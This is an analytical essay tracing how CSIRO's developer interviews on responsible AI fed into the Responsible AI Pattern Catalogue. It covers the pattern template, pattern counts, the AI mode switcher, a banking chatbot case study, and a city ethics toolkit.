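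Deng and colleagues found that studies since 2023 describe more routine fairness testing, more documentation and firmer company policies than earlier studies do. Developers may also care about ethics more than a list of gaps implies. CAIS's *AI Ethics Unwrapped* (2025) summarises design workshops with developers in Germany in which ethical principles strongly influenced design decisions. The workshops used hypothetical cases, though, so the developers did not have to work within a real budget or meet a real launch date.

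CSIRO's findings seem to differ most from other research in leaving out budgets and launch dates. More than 120 of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review mention companies giving responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, but none of the 13 CSIRO findings is about deadlines, staffing or support from management. Scientists at a public agency may feel less commercial pressure, or the subject may have had no obvious place in interviews about eight principles or in findings sorted by development stage.

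Privacy could be another difference. It came up in most of the CSIRO interviews, whereas de Morais Leça and colleagues found no direct reference to privacy or security in theirs. But they had asked a lot about bias and nothing explicit about responsible AI, while CSIRO's interviewees had received a list of principles that included privacy, so the contrast may come mostly from the questions. The focus on models seems not to be specific to CSIRO, because Deng and colleagues found that industry tools also deal mainly with model outputs and much less with earlier stages such as labelling data. CSIRO's interviewees could report little about systems in long-term use, probably because CSIRO is a research agency.

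## How did the findings shape the Pattern Catalogue?

In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu and colleagues also proposed remedies for the gaps they had found. They wrote these up as patterns, a format software engineers already knew. Over the next two years, the team turned a first list of 17 patterns into the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, but took most of the new material from published work rather than the 21 interviews.

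### The template and the first patterns

Lu and colleagues began with a template, so that every pattern would come with the same kinds of information:

- its name;
- its type, which is either process (something the team does) or product (something the team builds into the system);
- its objective, which is either trustworthiness or trust;
- who would use it, whom it affects, and at which stage of a project;
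- how relevant it is to each of the eight principles;
- the mechanisms that make it work;
- how widely it applies;
- its benefits and drawbacks;
- its known uses.

In this template, trustworthiness is how well a system meets the principles, and trust is the user's own estimate of that. The two can differ, since people may rely on a bad system or refuse to use a good one.

The field for drawbacks is useful because developers can see a pattern's possible downsides before they adopt it. Oddly, the template has no field for the problem the pattern solves, so readers have to infer it from the name and the benefits.

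Lu and colleagues concentrated on requirements, system design and operation when choosing the 17 patterns, because they thought areas such as testing and reliability already had plenty of solutions. The known uses listed for the patterns are mostly other people's products and tools, including Tesla's Autopilot and Microsoft's Fairlearn. These examples show that someone has built something similar, but not that it made a system more ethical.

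### The roadmap and the product patterns

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) then set out a research agenda in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*. They reviewed 159 studies that proposed concrete solutions and sorted the solutions into governance, development process and system design, which became the three groups of the catalogue. They also described eight design patterns and called for a pattern catalogue, partly to help developers deal with conflicts between principles.

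The roadmap cites the interview paper to support the point that AI systems combine AI and non-AI components. It repeats Findings 6 and 9, on vague requirements and on principles that override one another, in almost the same words but without mentioning the interviews. A reader could easily mistake both for results of the 159-study review.

In *Responsible-AI-by-Design*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) expanded the eight design patterns to 14 and drew a diagram showing where each takes effect in an AI system's working life. For example, before the system goes into service, a buyer can check its bill of materials, which lists its components and their suppliers. After an accident, investigators can check its "ethical black box", which records what the system and its operator did. This paper also cites the interview study, after criticising existing guidance for including "ad-hoc sets" with no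 link to the states of a finished product. That criticism seems to apply to the team's own first list.

### What the catalogue contains

To compile the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) carried out a multivocal literature review, which covers material from companies, governments and other practitioners as well as academic papers. They searched five academic sources and the first ten pages of Google results, up to 31 July 2022, and included 205 academic items and 69 others. One item could include several tools. For example, they counted the 13 tools they found on Microsoft's website as a single item. They excluded work that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms. One researcher screened the results, and another checked a random sample of the decisions.

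When the team found a solution in the review, they wrote it up as a pattern and searched by hand for more known uses. They relied partly on their own expertise to decide who would use each pattern and whom it would affect.

The three groups are for different people:

- **Governance patterns** are for regulators, managers and project teams. They include regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules, as well as ethics committees and diverse teams.
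- **Process patterns** are for developers and follow a project from requirements to operation. One is to check whether the system needs AI at all.
- **Product patterns** are features of the system or of the tools around it, such as the ethical black box.

Some problems need patterns from more than one group. An organisation can require a bill of materials for every AI system as a governance measure, but it also needs a registry, which is a product pattern, to store the records.

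The online version of CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* has a fuller template than the 2021 paper. It adds fields for context, problem, solution and related patterns, and drops the rating of how widely a pattern applies.

Published counts of the patterns differ. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of 63, but its table lists 62. The catalogue paper describes 55 but gives no total.

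| Group | Catalogue paper | Chatbot paper, text | Chatbot paper, table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Process | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Product | 14 | 22 | 21 |
| Total | 55 | 63 | 62 |

Seven product patterns explain most of the difference. They deal with fairness, privacy and explanation, and include a "discrimination mitigator" and a "random noise data generator". The catalogue paper may omit them because they are close to the algorithm-level techniques that its review excluded. The online catalogue now has a separate heading for patterns specific to one principle, where they would fit naturally. The one remaining pattern in the count of 63 looks like a mistake.

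### From a clinical override to the AI mode switcher

The AI mode switcher is the easiest pattern to trace from an interview to the catalogue. Participant 18 described clinicians who could overrule the system by sending a patient for review even if it had not flagged them. Lu and colleagues quoted this to support Finding 8, that using AI at all is a major design decision. They suggested that designers could make an AI component easy to turn off, or to switch from making decisions to making suggestions.

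The team split this idea into two patterns in 2021. The "AI mode switcher" was for turning the AI on and off, and its known uses included Apple's Siri and YouTube's video recommendations. The "decision mode switcher" was for overriding or reversing decisions, and its known uses were self-driving and driver-assistance systems. The roadmap has only the AI mode switcher, but it lists the vehicle systems as known uses and includes overriding among the mechanisms, so the team had apparently merged the two patterns.

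The catalogue keeps the merged pattern. According to CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, the problem is how to support human autonomy by letting users turn the AI component on and off efficiently. The solution combines several controls:

- a switch that can shut the AI component down immediately;
- a human expert who approves or overrides decisions in critical situations;
- a fallback that returns the system to its state before a decision;
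- a guard that allows the AI to run only under conditions set in advance;
- a channel through which users and operators can report bad decisions and near misses.

CSIRO lists two drawbacks. Once the AI is off, performance depends heavily on the quality of the other components. The pattern also may not suit systems that have to react almost instantly, because a person who keeps switching the AI on and off could make them work worse. The known uses are Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's self-driving cars with human safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus whose attendant can take over by braking.

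All three are vehicles, where a driver can see the road and may notice that the car is about to make a mistake, but a clinician who reviews only the patients flagged by the system will never see the ones it missed. Participant 18's safeguard depended on clinicians looking beyond the system's list, and the catalogue entry does not explain how a team should arrange that.

The patient is also missing from the entry. Elsewhere in the catalogue, CSIRO distinguishes AI users, such as loan officers, from "impacted subjects", such as loan applicants. The mode switcher entry lists operators, users and consumers as affected people, but not impacted subjects, and the reporting channel is for users and operators. CSIRO still lists contestability, which is meant for people like impacted subjects, as one of the principles the pattern serves.

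### Other findings that reappear

Nearly all of the first 17 patterns have a recognisable successor in the catalogue. Some of them match particular interview findings or remarks:

| From the interviews | First list (2021) | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Teams assess risk once and forget it (Finding 1) | Extensible, adaptive and dynamic risk assessment | The same, as a process pattern |
| Certificates for AI components could build trust (Finding 3) | Ethical credentials | Verifiable ethical credential |
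| Requirements are missing or vague (Finding 6) | Verifiable ethical requirements | Verifiable ethical requirement |
| Institutions can collaborate without giving up their data (participant 3) | Federated learner | Federated learner |
| Systems need checking after release (Finding 12) | Continuous validator | Continuous ethical validator |
| Teams should track data, model, code and settings together (Finding 13) | A mechanism within the continuous validator | Multi-level co-versioning and a co-versioning registry |

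A pattern that matches an interview comment may still have come from elsewhere. In federated learning, for example, each institution trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them. Participant 3 liked this approach for genomics. But Lu had co-written several papers on federated learning, which the catalogue paper cites, so the catalogue would probably have included the pattern anyway.

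A pattern can match a finding without solving the problem. An ethical credential is a digital certificate that others can verify, for example to check that a drone's operator has the right qualifications. Lu and colleagues' 2022 collection lists "set-once-and-forget" among the drawbacks of ethical credentials, which is very close to the criticism of risk assessments in Finding 1.

The pattern for verifiable requirements has a different weakness. Lu and colleagues advise teams to revise or remove any ethical requirement they cannot check. That would address the good feeling about the grass forecast, but they acknowledge that human-centred values are hard to measure. A hurried team could follow the advice by deleting the requirements that matter most to the people affected.

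### How far the influence went

The catalogue paper's 131 references include the roadmap, which Lu and colleagues say they built on, but none of the three interview papers. Some of the interview paper's wording still appears in the catalogue paper. The phrase "done-once-and-forget" from Finding 1 is there, with citations to five other works. Finding 9 also appears, but the 2021 version left the final decision to stakeholders, whereas the catalogue paper mentions only building balanced trade-offs "through patterns". Stakeholder engagement does have its own entry among the governance patterns.

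Lu, Zhu, Xu and Whittle worked on both the interview paper and the catalogue paper, but Sanderson and Douglas are not among the catalogue's authors. Douglas says insights from the interviews informed "a set of design patterns" for AI developers. This description fits the 2021 list and may not refer to anything later. In the online catalogue's list of the team's work, CSIRO puts the interview paper under software engineering, not with the papers on the catalogue.

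The governance group shows most clearly how much of the catalogue came from sources other than the interviews. Most of its patterns for regulators and company boards, such as trust marks and regulatory sandboxes, have no counterpart in the first list, which classed every pattern as process or product. The interviews therefore supplied some of the problems and, together with other sources, helped to produce the early patterns. The literature review supplied most of the catalogue's content, which makes the catalogue less dependent on 21 people at one agency.

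### Use and testing

The chatbot paper is the team's most detailed account of how a project might use the catalogue. Lu and colleagues, including some from the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian, went through the development of a financial-services chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant. They listed the tasks and risks at each of six stages, from planning to monitoring, and recommended patterns for each.

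The paper's planning example begins with a user story, a short statement of what a particular user needs. In this case, an Indigenous customer wants the chatbot to answer in both English and an Indigenous language. The team turns this into a testable requirement that every response come with several language options, including an Indigenous one. During implementation, the AI mode switcher becomes an approval step, in which developers review any settings that machine learning suggests before the chatbot goes live. For deployment, the paper suggests releasing the chatbot to a small group of customers first.

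For monitoring, Lu and colleagues recommend an ethical black box that stores customers' conversations, possibly in a ledger that nobody can alter. This would help an auditor, but if a customer typed in something private, the bank could not easily delete the conversation from such a ledger. The 2022 collection lists privacy as the black box's drawback, but the chatbot paper does not discuss the conflict between auditing and privacy.

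Lu and colleagues say the case demonstrates the catalogue's usefulness. It shows that people who know the catalogue well can find a relevant pattern for most stages of a project. The researchers also identified two new patterns, both for evaluating the chatbot's ethical performance. But they report no measured outcomes, such as fewer biased answers or problems found earlier, and they didn't compare the project with one that didn't use the catalogue. They also note that most organisations lack the capacity to examine each AI project deeply and rely heavily on project teams to assess themselves. Such teams might find it much harder to choose among some 60 patterns than the people who wrote the catalogue did.

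In the catalogue paper, Lu and colleagues said they planned to test the catalogue's usefulness, usability and effectiveness in industrial projects. Apart from the chatbot case, none of the team's papers on CSIRO's list, which runs to 2025, has a title that mentions such a test, though a paper could include one without mentioning it in the title. The team was also building a bank of questions for assessing AI risks and a software tool that would use the catalogue to suggest remedies. Two papers on the question bank came out in 2024.

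CSIRO's online version of the catalogue also includes patterns for interaction between people and AI, and a mapping to the European Union's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The mapping may give companies a more pressing reason to use the catalogue than the voluntary principles did. The team's book, *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, has a chapter on the catalogue, which Zhu cites. The *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* followed in 2025, with patterns for agents built on general-purpose AI models.

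### A similar toolkit in daily use

A study of another organisation suggests what a test of the catalogue should look for. In *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) studied a large European city that had written its own ethics manifesto and an accompanying toolkit. One researcher worked alongside two technical teams for five weeks from autumn 2023 and joined their meetings online for about three months before and after. The study drew on 13 formal interviews and 45 meetings, and the paper focuses on one team of five that kept using the toolkit.

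The toolkit centres on a workshop in which a team agrees on what its project is for, connects the project to the manifesto's values, rates itself on each value, and then lists the risks and possible remedies. One member becomes responsible for keeping the process going. In this team, that person turned workshop ideas into items on the team's ordinary task list, because the team would not consider doing anything that was not on it. The catalogue has similar patterns, which add ethical user stories to a team's task list and adapt its planning meetings.

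The workshops brought doubts into the open, but teams often left aware of more questions and disagreements than before. Rattay and colleagues found that the toolkit unsettled people's roles and made it less clear who was responsible for which decisions. They call the result moral stress, the anxiety of not knowing whether one can meet one's moral obligations. Team members repeatedly asked the visiting researcher what they were doing wrong. These teams were committed to the work, and the city had supported it for years, so a less willing team might well cope worse.

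This was a different toolkit, and the detailed evidence comes mainly from one small team. But Lu and colleagues anticipated a problem similar to the one that a workshop and a list of tasks caused in the city. They warn that one of their own governance patterns, a contract that sets out who is accountable if an AI system goes wrong, "may create stress for employees at all levels".
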